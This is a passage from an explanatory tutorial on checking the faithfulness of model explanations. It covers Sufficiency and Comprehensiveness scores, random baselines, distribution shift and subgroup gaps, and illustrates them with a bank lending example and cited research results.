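These scores can distinguish the two identical columns. Suppose A and B both equal 1, the teacher outputs A, and the evaluator replaces hidden values with 0.5. An explanation that names A has a Sufficiency of 0 and a Comprehensiveness of 0.5, while one that names B has a Sufficiency of 0.5 and a Comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible combination here.

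An even simpler check tests whether the attributions add up to the difference between the teacher's output for the instance and its output for the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods that guarantee this property pass trivially. The check can also miss serious mistakes. If the bank swapped the attributions for late payments and postcode in the table for its first applicant, the total would still be 0.42.

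Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness can disagree about which explanation is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two measures put explanations of the same output in opposite order. Suppose a model considers an applicant's debt in relation to income and returns these estimates of the chance of default (the figures are invented):

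| Columns visible | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| Late payments, debt and income | 0.90 |
| Late payments only | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.60 |
| Debt and income | 0.90 |
| Late payments and income | 0.70 |

An explanation that names late payments has a Sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, which is better than the 0.30 for one that names debt. But Comprehensiveness favours debt, because hiding debt lowers the estimate by 0.20, while hiding late payments doesn't change it. Sufficiency measures how closely the named column alone reproduces the model's estimate, and Comprehensiveness measures how much the estimate drops without that column. An evaluator who reports only one of these scores is therefore choosing one definition of an important column.

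Neither score means much without a baseline. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, random words had a better average Sufficiency (0.005, where lower is better) than words chosen by attention (0.022), although 0.022 looks excellent on its own. The evaluator can make the same comparison for one instance by scoring many random selections of the same size on that input.

Hase and colleagues' results suggest that this is a demanding standard. The best-scoring of up to about 1,000 random selections per input beat LIME on Sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. On SNLI, the teacher lost an average of 20 points of confidence when it saw only the words that LIME selected, but none with the best random selection. However, a search that optimises the score directly has an advantage, and a selection may preserve the teacher's confidence by accident.

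### How far distribution shift affects these checks

The teacher may respond strangely to an input with most of its words missing. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in several ways and found that accuracy depended on what replaced them. With one model, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when a vector of zeros replaced the words than when a mask token did. The choice of replacement can therefore affect an explanation's score even when the selected words are the same.

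Hase and colleagues also compared ordinary teachers with teachers whose training included inputs with missing words. On BoolQ, removing the words found by random search lowered confidence by an average of 55.78 points for the ordinary teachers but only 31.62 for the others. Hase and colleagues explain that words that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Since the two groups of teachers are different models, the 24-point gap does not measure the error in any particular explanation's score.

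*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of changes to the input within some tolerance and the model's training covered changes of that kind. The bank's existing model would fail the second condition if it had never trained on rows with missing columns, even if the attribution predicted its outputs well.

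A developer can also exploit unfamiliar inputs deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds an algorithm to a classifier to inflate its explanation scores. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the algorithm raised the Comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. Someone checking a single explanation therefore needs to know that the teacher being tested behaves the same way as the one that made the decision.

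### From an average to a new case

A high average is a reason to expect a correct prediction on a new instance. If the applicant comes from the same population as the test set and we know nothing else about her, 95% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a student given her selected columns would predict correctly.

A student can do well with an unfaithful explanation, so the score is not the chance that the applicant's explanation is correct. Method A names a decisive feature in 90% of its explanations. If we learn that the student's prediction for the applicant was correct, the chance that method A named a decisive feature for her rises from 90% to 900/950, or about 95%. But to calculate this we need to know how method A fails, which we can't learn from the average alone.

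Scores for subgroups can make the expectation for one instance more precise. Suppose the 100 instances for which method A names an irrelevant feature are exactly the self-employed applicants. The student is 50% accurate for them and 100% accurate for everyone else, so knowing whether an applicant is self-employed is far more informative than knowing the overall score of 95%. If the 100 instances were scattered at random, every large subgroup would score about 95%, and splitting the data would add only noise.

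Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, propose a way to measure how misleading an average can be for subgroups. They study simple models that imitate a more complicated one, either around a single instance or across the whole dataset, and measure how closely the two agree. Their maximum gap from the average is

$$\Delta = \max_j \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i - \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i \in G_j} L_i\right]$$

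where $L_i$ is the performance on instance $i$, and $G_j$ is a subgroup with $N_j$ members. An evaluator could use the same formula for the student test by setting $L_i$ to 1 when the student is right and 0 when it is wrong. In the example with self-employed applicants, the gap is 95 − 50 = 45 points.

They tested four explanation methods on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants, with subgroups based on sex or race. Agreement for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. Training the explanation models to give more weight to poorly served groups often narrowed the gaps but did not eliminate them. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also found differences between groups, which were more likely when the model being explained was complex and nonlinear. Neither paper measures retained performance, but both give reason to check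 whether an average applies equally to everyone.

Subgroups based on the predicted class can also be useful. On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues gave a model only the words that appear in both sentences. These words provided an average of 0.415 bits of information when the second sentence followed from the first, but 0.177 bits when the relationship was neutral. The researchers grouped the examples by their true labels, which are unknown for a new case, so an evaluator would have to use the teacher's predictions instead.

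A subgroup may score low because its outcomes are harder to predict even with every feature, so the evaluator should compare the student with a full-feature model on the same group. The student may also have learned mainly from other groups. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a subgroup's average PVI is not its usable information, because the model was optimised for the whole dataset.

Accuracy estimates for small groups are imprecise. If the true accuracy is 95%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 100 test instances and 5 with 20. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations of characteristics because the samples would have been too small. An evaluator who tries many subgroups will also find some with low scores by chance, so it is better to choose the groups in advance or confirm the result on new data.

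Other research tries to identify unreliable explanations one instance at a time. *Selective Explanations* (2024) studies fast explainers, which are networks trained to predict a slower method's output. Measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement among 20 of these networks, identified the inputs on which the fast explanation was furthest from a high-quality one. A user could then use more computation on those inputs. This checks the fast explanation against the slower method, so it would miss any mistake built into the slower method.

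*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead compares explanations from several models that make equivalent predictions. Each instance's reliability score is the average agreement between explanations over all pairs of models. When the score was above 0.7, the explanation from a model left out of the calculation agreed 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. The paper describes the score as a heuristic with no formal guarantees. The bank can use it to detect when another equally good model would have produced a different explanation for the applicant's refusal. But if the bank's own model is the exception, its explanation could be correct and still disagree with all the others.
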